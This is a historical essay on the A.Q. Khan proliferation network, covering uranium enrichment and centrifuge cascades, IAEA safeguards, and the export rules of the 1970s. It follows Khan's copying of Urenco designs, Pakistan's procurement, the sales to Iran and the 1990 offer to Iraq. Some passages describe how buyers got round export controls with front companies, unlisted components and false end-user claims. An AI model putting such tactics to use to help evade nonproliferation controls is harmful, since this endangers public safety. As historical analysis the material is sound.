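# The A.Q. Khan network and the limits of nuclear controls aimed at states

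## How enrichment, inspections and export rules worked by the mid-1970s

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who built Pakistan's uranium-enrichment programme on designs copied from Europe and later sold the same technology abroad. He and his partners did both through a loose group of suppliers, middlemen and workshops known as the Khan network. The network began in the 1970s as a purchasing operation for Pakistan and collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments seized a cargo of enrichment equipment on its way to Libya. Its known customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea.

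International controls meant to prevent sales like Khan's were in place the whole time. Iran's inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) entered into force on 15 May 1974, thirteen years before the network first helped Iran with enrichment. Some of the workshops that later made parts for Libya were in countries that had joined the main group of nuclear exporters and promised to apply its rules. Albright and Hinderstein wrote in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) that Khan had bought and sold for more than two decades with the help of associates on four continents. They were most disturbed by how poorly the controls had done at exposing him. This was partly because of what governments chose to monitor when they wrote the rules between 1968 and 1978, before Khan had sold anything.

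### Enrichment and the gas centrifuge

A uranium bomb needs uranium that is mostly the isotope uranium-235. Only about 0.7 percent of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, and nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for weapons. Ordinary chemical methods cannot separate the two isotopes, so enrichment plants exploit their small difference in mass. The other route to a bomb uses plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and must be extracted in a separate reprocessing plant.

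The main obstacle to making a nuclear bomb is getting the uranium or plutonium. "There is no secret to making a nuclear bomb," the Harvard nuclear expert Matthew Bunn told The Christian Science Monitor for its 2004 article *The spread of nuclear know-how*; he thought the hard part was the material. Controls therefore concentrate on uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them usable.

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that holds uranium in gas form. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, the lighter ones collect nearer the centre, and the machine draws off a stream very slightly richer in uranium-235. To enrich it further, operators feed the stream through a chain of centrifuges called a cascade. Each machine handles only a little gas, so they also run many side by side. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that 500 of Pakistan's first mass-deployed type, the P-1, could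 make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. At that rate, one bomb a year takes some 2,000 machines. Libya ordered 10,000 of the faster P-2, enough for roughly ten bombs a year.

Engineers rate such plants in separative work units, which measure how much sorting a plant does. Each batch of uranium has a calculated "value" that depends only on its mass and enrichment. The separative work is the value of the product plus the value of the leftover waste, minus the value of the uranium that went in. A plant's yearly capacity is roughly the capacity of one machine multiplied by the number of machines.

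Outsiders cannot tell a plant's purpose from its rating. With the same number of units a year, a plant can produce a large amount of reactor fuel or a small amount of bomb material, and most of the effort comes early. Out of a thousand atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. A plant has to remove about 825 of the uranium-238 atoms to reach 4 percent uranium-235, and only about 167 more to reach 90 percent. (This calculation ignores the uranium-235 lost in the waste.) A state that enriches uranium for its power stations has legally done most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon, and outsiders have to rely on inspection to know that it has gone no further.

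### The treaty and its inspectors

The legal basis for inspection is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970 after 40 states ratified it. The IAEA (2007) describes the treaty as a balance of rights and obligations. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These states undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in exchange they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty does not forbid them to enrich uranium. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty, and inspectors there could check only the reactors or materials covered by separate agreements.

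Inspections in member states without nuclear weapons follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. Specialists call the arrangement comprehensive safeguards because it covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. Its stated aim is to detect in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of that material to weapons, and to deter diversion through the risk of early discovery.

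The IAEA likens its method to financial accounting. The state sets up its own system for measuring and recording its uranium and plutonium. It sends the IAEA an initial report on everything it holds, then reports each change in its stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. Inspectors visit and check the records against their own measurements and samples. Seals and cameras help them confirm that nothing has moved between visits. The result for each accounting area within a site is the amount of material unaccounted for over a given period, with a margin of error.

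Governments deliberately kept the inspectors' powers narrow. Under the IAEA model agreement, inspections must not hamper a state's economic development or interfere unduly with its nuclear industry, and the agency may request only the minimum information it needs. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" within declared sites, usually with one day to one week's notice, though some visits may be unannounced. The yearly limit for an ordinary reactor is 50 inspector-days. If the IAEA finds a state's information inadequate, it can ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it must first consult the state and obtain its agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute goes to the agency's Board of Governors, a body of member governments, which can demand urgent action.

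This system hardly covers machinery. The model agreement defines a "facility" as a reactor, an enrichment plant or another place that handles nuclear material, so a workshop that makes centrifuge parts but holds no uranium does not count. States must give notice when they ship or receive more than a small quantity of nuclear material, but not when they ship or receive equipment, so a government could buy centrifuges abroad without reporting the purchase. It had to describe the plant itself to the IAEA at some point before uranium went in, but if it kept the plant secret, inspectors checking the accounts at its declared sites had little chance of finding out. The IAEA acknowledges that for many years its inspectors concentrated on the material that states had declared and drew their conclusions one facility at a time. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, gave them wider access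 only in 1997.

### The export rules

Exporting states were responsible for controlling equipment. Under Article III of the NPT, a member may not supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material concerned will be under safeguards. The treaty does not define that phrase. According to the Zangger Committee's paper on its own history (2026), fifteen actual and potential suppliers met informally in Vienna from 1971 to 1974, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. They also wanted common conditions of sale "on a basis of fair commercial competition", since a company that insisted on inspections could otherwise lose the order to a rival that did not. The members decided that their understandings would not be legally binding in themselves and that each government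 would apply them through its national export law.

Ten governments announced in August 1974 that they would export certain nuclear goods only under safeguards, and the IAEA published their letters the next month as *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). The attached list became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it "triggers" safeguards in the receiving country. A buyer outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to agree not to use material from the supplied plant in a nuclear explosive, to let the IAEA inspect that material, and not to re-export the goods to another country outside the treaty unless that country accepted the same inspections.

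These conditions applied only to buyers outside the NPT. The reasoning was that a treaty member had already placed all its material under inspection, so a sale to Iran, for example, needed no further promise. The export rule therefore depended on inspections that were weak on undeclared material and plants.

The list also covered reactors in more detail than enrichment. Reactors and their equipment took up seven entries, from pressure vessels to coolant pumps. Enrichment had one, which an annex explained as "each of the major items of equipment" for separating uranium isotopes, without mentioning centrifuges. According to the Zangger Committee, its members added a few specific enrichment items in December 1978 and more detail on centrifuges only in February 1984.

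On 18 May 1974, while the committee was finishing its work, India tested a nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold to India and that used heavy water from the United States. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that Kissinger, then secretary of state, admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy". It also reports that his officials saw two gaps in the Zangger list, which covered equipment but not technology (designs and know-how) and did not bind France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT.

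Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states, and he chose the latter. Seven governments began talks in London in April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France took part on condition that the group would decide everything by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. These talks were the start of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which settled its guidelines that autumn, grew to fifteen members and allowed the IAEA to publish them in early 1978.

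The result, the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), went further than the Zangger rules. Suppliers would sell listed items to a state without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards, and only after its government had formally ruled out explosive use. They would "exercise restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The buyer of an enrichment plant had to agree to get the supplier's consent before enriching uranium above 20 percent or passing on the plant or its technology. Complete centrifuges now appeared on the list by name.

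Under the guidelines, if a buyer received centrifuge technology and later built another centrifuge plant, suppliers would also presume for at least 20 years that the plant was a copy, and safeguards would apply to it. But this applied only if the supplier had authorised the original transfer, and the text defined technology as technical data "in physical form" that the supplying country had designated as important. A stolen design, or one that an engineer carried in his head, therefore created no obligation.

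In practice, an official in the exporting country checked a local company's application to see whether the item was on the list and which state it was going to, and relied on a written assurance from that state's government. No supplier had to report equipment sales to the IAEA, so the licensing officers who knew about machines and the inspectors who knew about uranium had no routine way to share information. Albright and Hinderstein observed that, as late as 2005, suppliers did not routinely tell the IAEA which exports they had refused.

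### What the drafters took for granted

None of these documents states its premises, but the procedures imply that a government is the party that matters at every step. It signs the agreement, keeps the accounts, applies for the goods and gives the assurance. This was a fair picture in the mid-1970s. Governments had carried out every nuclear test, and enrichment cost so much that only states, or companies backed by them, had attempted it on a large scale. A State Department paper of July 1974, now in the National Security Archive collection, did warn that "even subnational groups" might one day threaten the United States with nuclear violence. But it treated those groups as possible users of a bomb, and a main recommendation was a forum for exporting countries. As far as anyone knows, all of Khan's customers were governments, but the rules did not provide for a seller who obtained no export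 licence and gave no assurances.

They also expected the technology to come from a handful of industrial countries. That explains Kissinger's preference for a small meeting and the months his staff spent on France, whose lack of cooperation the same State Department paper called the greatest potential obstacle to effective export controls. If there were so few suppliers, one exporter outside the group could undo the effort, but an agreement among seven could nearly close the market, at least for complete plants. Enforcement at home was the weak point. When the guidelines went to the IAEA in January 1978, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland said in notes printed in the IAEA circular that they did not yet have the laws to apply the technology rules in full.

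Finally, the lists depended on officials being able to recognise goods as nuclear. The deals that worried Washington in 1974 and 1975, including West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil and France's with Pakistan, involved goods of that kind. A note in the IAEA circular of 1974 states that separate supply of a reactor's internal parts is "considered unlikely", because the company that sells the reactor has to guarantee that it works. The note covers only reactors, but it reflects how the nuclear trade then worked, with customers buying plants from vendors who guaranteed them. Enrichment looked equally hard to disguise, because most of the world's capacity used an older process, gaseous diffusion, which needs enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity.

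Centrifuges were hard to control under these rules. Each machine is small, and a buyer can order its parts separately from ordinary engineering firms. Many of the materials and tools are dual-use, meaning they also have other industrial uses. The suppliers left such goods off the trigger list, although according to the National Security Archive they understood the problem at the time. They probably saw little choice, since a list of common industrial products would have burdened much innocent trade and any member could have blocked it. The group did not adopt a dual-use list until 1992. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?* states that the group held no regular meetings from 1978 to 1991. George Vest, the American official who had led much of the negotiation, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements but could not stop a country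 from developing its own nuclear capabilities.

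## 1972–1986: Khan copies centrifuge designs and buys for Pakistan

Khan first worked on centrifuges as an ordinary employee of FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that he joined in May 1972. He had moved from Pakistan to Europe in 1961 and studied metallurgy in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. FDO was a subcontractor of Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco, an enrichment consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting. He had no official clearance to do so, but his employers agreed to this visit and many later ones.

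In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered his services. Late that year UCN had him translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges into Dutch, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), citing a Dutch government inquiry, reports that he also did metallurgical research for the 4-M, a highly secret centrifuge. Slijper works for a group that campaigns against the arms trade, but he quotes court records and internal government papers at length. When the affair became public, a British member of parliament defended Urenco by pointing out that Khan had never worked for it (Hansard, 1979). But the consortium had shared its technology with outside firms, and Khan got access to it by working for one of them.

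Accounts differ on what Khan took. Laufer says he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. The Dutch economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told the lower house of parliament in January 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only contacts with Urenco's suppliers and knowledge about them. This is hard to accept in full, because both of Pakistan's main centrifuge types descend from Urenco designs (Laufer and Slijper disagree about which designs), and an FDO photographer, Frits Veerman, told officials in 1976 that Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. But Khan was still writing to Veerman for secret material in 1977, so his collection was probably incomplete.

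The supplier contacts may have been as useful to Khan as the drawings, because he learned from them which engineering firms could already make parts to Urenco's standard. When the Dutch government released the annexes of its inquiry thirty years later, it blacked out the company names. Brinkhorst (2005) wrote in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* that one reason was that the identity of certain manufacturers is itself sensitive.

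### Warnings and missed chances

Veerman's warnings are the best-documented missed chance. In the memo *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), the Dutch interior ministry accepts that he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975 to report a foreign colleague, and called again when nothing seemed to happen. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In September 1976, once it was clear that Khan would not return from Pakistan, the parent company's directors invited Veerman to a meeting, where he detailed his suspicions. An officer of the BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, was present.

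In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of classified items. Veerman later told the BVD that a director had said it would be better to burn the letter. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority later concluded that his reports had probably contributed to his dismissal.

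The authorities had other reasons to suspect Khan while he was still in the country. In October 1975 he reportedly asked suspicious questions at a nuclear trade fair in Switzerland, and FDO moved him away from enrichment work. This limited what more he could learn, but nobody stopped him from leaving for Pakistan on 15 December.

Ruud Lubbers was the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and prime minister in 1986. He told Dutch radio in August 2005 that the Netherlands had held off from acting against Khan in both years because the CIA wanted to learn more about his activities, according to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). Rediff (2005) quotes Lubbers's summary of the American approach: "do not arrest that man; just let him go ahead."

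The evidence for this is thin. Lubbers was speaking up to thirty years after the events. Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report* notes that the US State Department declined to comment. In the Tweede Kamer debate, one member said the justice minister had found no source supporting the story. Another objected that the minister had since admitted that the criminal file on Khan was missing.

American records are also hard to reconcile with Lubbers's account. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) describes an intelligence estimate from December 1975, the month Khan left, that covered only a plutonium bomb for Pakistan. The CIA and the State Department discovered the centrifuge project in 1978. The CIA may still have asked the Dutch to wait, since officers who watch a suspect do not always tell the analysts. If it did, the surveillance gave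 Washington little warning. Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst who followed Pakistan's programme from the mid-1980s, also contradicted Lubbers's account of that decade. He told Slijper that Washington had raised Khan and his Dutch supplier with The Hague very frequently, and that Dutch inaction had frustrated him.

### The Dutch prosecution

Press reports in 1979 forced the Dutch government to investigate. Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive on the Dutch nuclear industry, compares the secret 1979 report with the version that parliament received in February 1980. According to the public version, there was no conclusive proof that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, but it was plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time. The public version omitted the secret report's finding that Khan had obtained parts of the 4-M technology.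 That finding became public only in 2005.

In January 1980 a member of parliament asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had kept the breach from Britain, a partner in Urenco, for four years. She replied that one issue in the Dutch report was how far Dutch officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities, according to Hansard (1980).

On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for trying to obtain secret centrifuge data. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because it was unclear whether he had received the summons. The ruling did not settle whether he had committed espionage, and prosecutors could have started again. In June 1986 they decided against it, saying that too much time had passed. Laufer adds that they saw no way to serve him a summons in Pakistan or recover the documents he had taken there.

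### Kahuta and its first orders

By then Khan had been running his own laboratory for a decade. He had first worked under Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission but quarrelled with it, and in July 1976 Bhutto gave him separate control of enrichment. His Engineering Research Laboratory built its plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and enriched uranium for the first time on 4 April 1978. General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, renamed the laboratory after Khan in 1981.

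Pakistan had few skilled technicians and could not make most of the equipment itself. Its agents started buying before Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975 a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company about inverters, the electrical devices that control centrifuge motors.

Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited a study of the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, described Pakistan's procurement methods to an IAEA forum in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007). Embassies were central, and agents often paid up to 50 percent above the market price. Fitzpatrick thought Khan's personal connections were possibly his most important contribution. Khan wrote to former colleagues for technical information and drew old acquaintances into the business. One was Henk Slebos, a friend from his student days in Delft, who had worked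 for another UCN subcontractor and became a regular supplier in 1977.

### Where the export rules stopped

Inspections were no obstacle because Pakistan was outside the NPT. The suppliers' rule on copied plants did not cover stolen designs. The only remaining control was export licensing, and whether an item needed a licence depended on the wording of the export control lists.

A Dutch case shows how much that wording mattered. Between November 1976 and September 1979, the firm Van Doorne's Transmissie exported 6,200 steel tubes to Pakistan, until customs officers held a further 300 at Schiphol airport. According to Slijper, the managers were convinced that the tubes were for centrifuges, and the economics ministry had known of the deal from the start. A court still acquitted the company in 1984 because it could not be proven that the tubes had been specifically developed for centrifuges.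 The NPT's phrase "especially designed or prepared" left room for the same defence, even when the buyer's purpose was fairly clear.

Inverters, as dual-use items, were not on the trigger list. Britain discovered that Pakistan had been buying them from the British operations of an American company, Emerson Electric. In November 1978 it warned other suppliers of a "potentially serious loophole", according to National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011). Britain banned inverter exports and asked them to do the same, but it was too late to stop one shipment, and Pakistani engineers soon learned to copy the inverters. According to NonPro Archive's *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary of a Foreign Office file, British officials recognised that Pakistan already had the technology to make inverters and that delay might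 be the best they could achieve.

The United States sent about 300 appeals of its own to foreign governments in three years. According to Williamson's *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (1981), most concerned goods that existing export commitments did not clearly cover. In response, a West German diplomat called his country's controls "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a good deal there. Swedish officials worried about how to control goods that were not on the list. But France stopped 9,000 of the 10,000 centrifuge parts in one order, and Switzerland seized about 500 rotors, the first instalment of some 6,500.

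Williamson, an official at the US arms control agency, estimated the total delay to Pakistan's enrichment programme at about two years. His agency had initiated nearly all the appeals and had an interest in a good result, but the seizures make some delay credible.

### How the buyers adapted

As governments tightened controls in the late 1970s, Pakistan bought individual components instead of complete units. It also looked for unfinished goods, which export controls did not necessarily cover, and built workshops to make as many parts as possible at home. American officials had wanted Pakistan to do its own manufacturing because this would tie up its scarce engineers. Domestic manufacturing did slow the programme, but it also left Pakistan with an industry that could make centrifuge parts, which Khan could later offer to other states.

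Williamson reported that Pakistan was meanwhile using cover organisations at home and in Europe, Canada and the Middle East. In a 1981 sale by the Dutch electronics company Philips, neither the goods nor the stated customer looked nuclear-related. Philips sold equipment worth 800,000 guilders to a Swiss letterbox company set up by Slebos, which resold it to a chemical firm in Islamabad that Slijper identifies as a cover for Khan's project. Brinkhorst, describing what seems to be the same trade, told the Tweede Kamer that Philips had supplied spare parts for industrial cooling machines, which it sold by the hundred every year, and had believed the chemical firm was the real user.

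Fitzpatrick reports that Peter Griffin, a British engineer who supplied Khan for 25 years, boasted that his shipments had always complied with the export controls of the day. Griffin had an interest in saying so, and Fitzpatrick does not test the claim. But Fitzpatrick also said that "black" in "black market" often meant "shades of grey", and the claim is believable for much of the trade because so few of the goods needed a licence.

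Other suppliers did break the law, but the penalties were light. In October 1983 Dutch customs caught Slebos sending an American oscilloscope, an electronic measuring instrument, to Pakistan without a licence. He told the court he had known his goods might be needed for enrichment. He had carried on because he was short of money and risked only "a possible fine". The court gave him a year in prison, but in 1986 an appeal court reduced this to a six-month suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders. His Swiss letterbox company had made a profit of 450,000 guilders in 1981 alone.

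Dutch officials also tried to stop Slebos informally. They warned manufacturers not to deal with him, and several complied, but in 1985 the economics ministry conceded to his lawyer that only listed goods needed a licence. Officials did not yet have a catch-all control, a power to stop unlisted goods on suspicion. A refusal by one country also did not bind other countries. The ministry blocked the sale of a Japanese-made lathe to a fertiliser company in Rawalpindi, which it suspected of buying for the nuclear programme. According to Slebos's lawyer, the company then bought two identical machines directly from Japan.

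### Afghanistan and the American response

The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979, as U.S. law required once the government knew about the enrichment plant. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States now needed Pakistan's help. President Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, writes that two aid packages worth billions followed, and that for ten years the United States treated Pakistan's bomb as less important than the war. CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials believed Washington was "reconciled" to their nuclear capability.

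Efforts to block individual shipments continued. Williamson's memo lists an approach to France in March 1981, and the Swiss seizure was recent when he wrote. But Pakistan's government no longer faced much penalty for ordering the goods, and other governments could see this. Lubbers said he had regarded the matter as "American business" and not as a Dutch responsibility. Some of the Europeans' reluctance predated the invasion of Afghanistan. In November 1979, a month before the invasion, Carter's envoy Gerard Smith found "little enthusiasm" for a tougher line among British, French, Dutch and West German officials.

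### Spare parts and open routes

By the mid-1980s Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, according to Laufer. Kahuta was moving from the P-1 to the faster P-2, which left Khan with a surplus of P-1 parts. He also reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services believed he was working only for Pakistan's programme and apparently missed the change.

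His suppliers had stayed in business. Fitzpatrick counted at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen who dealt with Khan over the years, and Slebos claimed to have worked with perhaps a thousand European firms, most of which may not have known where their products ended up. Some of the trade already ran through the Persian Gulf. Slebos had routed the oscilloscope through Sharjah, and in 1982 he had ordered several hundred kilograms of depleted uranium for delivery to Dubai, but the authorities stopped the shipment. Western governments were watching for goods going into Pakistan. Pakistan belonged to neither the NPT nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it had made no commitment under either to control Khan's exports.

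## 1987–1997: The first sales to Iran, and reforms prompted by Iraq

Iran was the Khan network's first known foreign customer. Western contracts worth about $10 billion lapsed after the 1979 revolution, and in the mid-1980s Iran looked without success for partners in Argentina, France, Germany and Spain to finish its power reactor at Bushehr. Iranian officials later told inspectors that Iran had therefore decided to get enrichment technology on the black market, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007). This explanation suits Iran because it presents the secrecy as forced. The IAEA said it could not yet judge the original purpose of parts of the programme.

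Iran also asked Pakistan's government for help. According to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (2009), General Zia told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians but to give them nothing substantial. In 1987 the two countries' atomic energy commissions agreed on peaceful cooperation, including training for at least six Iranians.

Khan could also offer surplus P-1 parts, a full set of designs and a list of firms that could make the remaining parts. Only Pakistan's president had the authority to question what he shipped. In the late 1980s he began publishing articles on centrifuges in technical journals. Albright and Hinderstein think these may have served as advertising.

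### The 1987 sale

Iranian officials met Khan's associates in Dubai in 1987. *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (Lewis, 2005) cites a Washington Post report that the sellers were Mohamed Farouq, a businessman, and Heinz Mebus, a German engineer. Farouq ran a computer trading company that had supplied Khan. His nephew, Buhary Syed Ali Tahir, later became the main organiser of the network's sales.

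The sellers set out their offer on a single handwritten page. After Iran had shown it to inspectors, Goldschmidt (2005) described it to the IAEA's board in *Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt (GOV/OR.1119) (Excerpts)*. The page listed a dismantled sample centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines, supporting equipment, and the means to turn enriched uranium into metal and cast it. In a later statement, Goldschmidt (2005) noted that the page had no dates, names, signatures or addresses.

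Prices on the list reportedly ran from millions of dollars to hundreds of millions. Iran reportedly paid $3 million for only some of the items. It told the IAEA that it had received some components of two dismantled centrifuges, with drawings and specifications. It bought other items itself, using the network's information on suppliers. Khan had probably taken much the same things from the Netherlands twelve years earlier.

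Iran also received a 15-page document on making and casting uranium metal, which Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, called "related to the fabrication of nuclear weapons components". Iran said the network had included it without being asked. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* finds this claim hard to reconcile with what is known about the exchange of price lists, but the IAEA found no sign that Iran had used the document.

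Some accounts describe a much larger deal. Laufer mentions a suspected agreement to help Iran build a plant of 50,000 P-1 machines, and shipments of parts from 1989. The IAEA concluded in 2007 that Iran's account of a smaller deal was consistent with the agency's evidence, which included interviews with members of the network. Iran said that only three researchers had worked on the project between 1987 and 1993. Iran and the network both had reasons to understate the trade, but the IAEA had better evidence than anyone else who has described it.

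### An offer to Iraq

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Iraqi intelligence received an offer to help build a nuclear bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Project AB* identifies the middleman as Malik Zahid, a Pakistani who claimed to work for a company owned by Khan's brother. He brought a one-page proposal headed "Project A.B.", which inspectors later took to mean "atomic bomb".

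The Day's *Saddam weighed nuclear 'package' deal* (2010) quotes the network as telling Iraq that Pakistan had needed ten years and $300 million to get a bomb, but that with Pakistan's experience and contacts Iraq could have one in about three years for $150 million. *Here We WMD Again*, by the former United Nations inspector Ritter, gives the terms as $5 million for a bomb design, a 10 percent commission on parts supplied through a Dubai office, and free technical advice. Two or three scientists could also resign and join the project if absolutely necessary.

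Iraq was an odd choice of customer because it had just fought an eight-year war with Iran. The Iraqi intelligence officers thought the motive was money. The Wilson Center's *Correspondence between the MIC and the Petro Chemical Group Regarding a Letter* (1990) contains translations of their memo and the replies.

Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leader of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, wrote that his organisation had ignored such proposals in the past because "hostile parties" used them for entrapment. Albright and Hinderstein add that Pakistan was an American ally, which made a trap seem more likely. The programme still asked the intelligence service to get a sample of the design and its calculations, provided the service could guarantee that nobody was testing Iraq's intentions.

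Iraqi officials later said that they never received a sample. In January 1991 an American-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq from Kuwait, which left little time for a deal. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan's Bomb Offer to Saddam's Iraq* (2010) treats the request for a sample as evidence that the programme took the offer seriously. That seems right, although asking for a sample was also an easy way to find out whether the seller was a fraud.

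### What inspectors found in 1991

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Before the war, they knew only what Iraq had declared there. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by one of the chief inspectors, reports that the declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site.

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered the country to declare all material and plants that could serve a nuclear weapons programme, and told the IAEA to inspect them. Iraq at first denied having any weapons-usable material. When inspectors reached Tuwaitha in May, they found bombed buildings stripped of equipment, and debris scattered to hide what had gone on there.

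Foreign intelligence then gave the inspectors reconnaissance photographs that showed Iraqis digging up large discs near the site soon after the inspectors left. The discs were magnets for electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned decades before. Iraqi guards turned the next inspection team away from a military camp where the equipment was stored, and when the team got in three days later, the equipment was gone. At another camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

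On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment projects, one of them using centrifuges. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, early estimates valued the programme at about $5 billion and later ones at double that. David Kay, who led two of the inspections, estimated that 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers had taken part in the nuclear work.

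Iraq had bought much of what it needed from ordinary companies. In 1987 it acquired part of H+H Metalform, a German firm that made machines for shaping metal into thin-walled tubes. The trigger list did not cover such machines. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes how, after the purchase, the firm supplied equipment, components and expertise to Iraq's missile and centrifuge programmes.

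### The dual-use list of 1992

In April 1992, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in Warsaw to control dual-use goods, which are industrial products also useful for enrichment or weapons work. The list included certain machine tools, strong metals and electrical inverters. Members would refuse a sale if the goods were meant for a nuclear explosive or a nuclear plant outside safeguards, or if the risk of diversion to either was unacceptable. They would also ask the buyer to state the end use.

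This closed several of the gaps that Pakistan had used in the 1970s and 1980s. Britain previously had to ask other governments one by one to stop selling inverters, but those governments could now block such sales under an agreed rule. Members also promised to tell each other when they refused a dual-use sale, and to consult before approving essentially the same sale. This might have stopped the Pakistani company from buying its lathes directly from Japan after the Dutch blocked a sale.

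The rule also applied to buyers inside the NPT, so an exporter could no longer assume that a treaty member such as Iraq or Iran was safe to supply. In the same year, the group made comprehensive safeguards a condition for new sales of trigger-list goods to states without nuclear weapons. This condition excluded Pakistan but not Iran.

The list's effectiveness still depended on where the seller was and what the buyer wrote on the end-user certificate. Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, did not belong to the group. Even in a member state, an official who received a plausible certificate might have no reason to doubt it. Iran obtained vacuum equipment, special steel and high-strength aluminium from abroad in the late 1990s, well after the list was in place.

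### The second sale to Iran

In 1993, a year after the Warsaw meeting, the network returned to Iran with a larger offer. By Iran's account, someone from the network spoke to an employee of a company that bought computers for the state planning organisation. Officials there passed the offer to their superiors, and Iran's atomic energy organisation took it over. The IAEA could not confirm that the network had approached Iran first.

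The deal covered parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges and another set of P-1 drawings. Iran made a first payment of $3 million, and deliveries began in January 1994. The IAEA later concluded that Libya, another early customer, had ordered most of the goods, but that they had gone to Iran instead between 1994 and 1996.

These machines gave Iran little immediate capacity. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that they could produce enough material for only about a quarter of a bomb a year. They were either retired Pakistani machines or made by the network's contractors, and they arrived in pieces. Some reportedly broke when the Iranians unpacked and tried to assemble them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) shows that even the drawings largely duplicated those Iran had received in 1987, and that inspectors wanted to know why.

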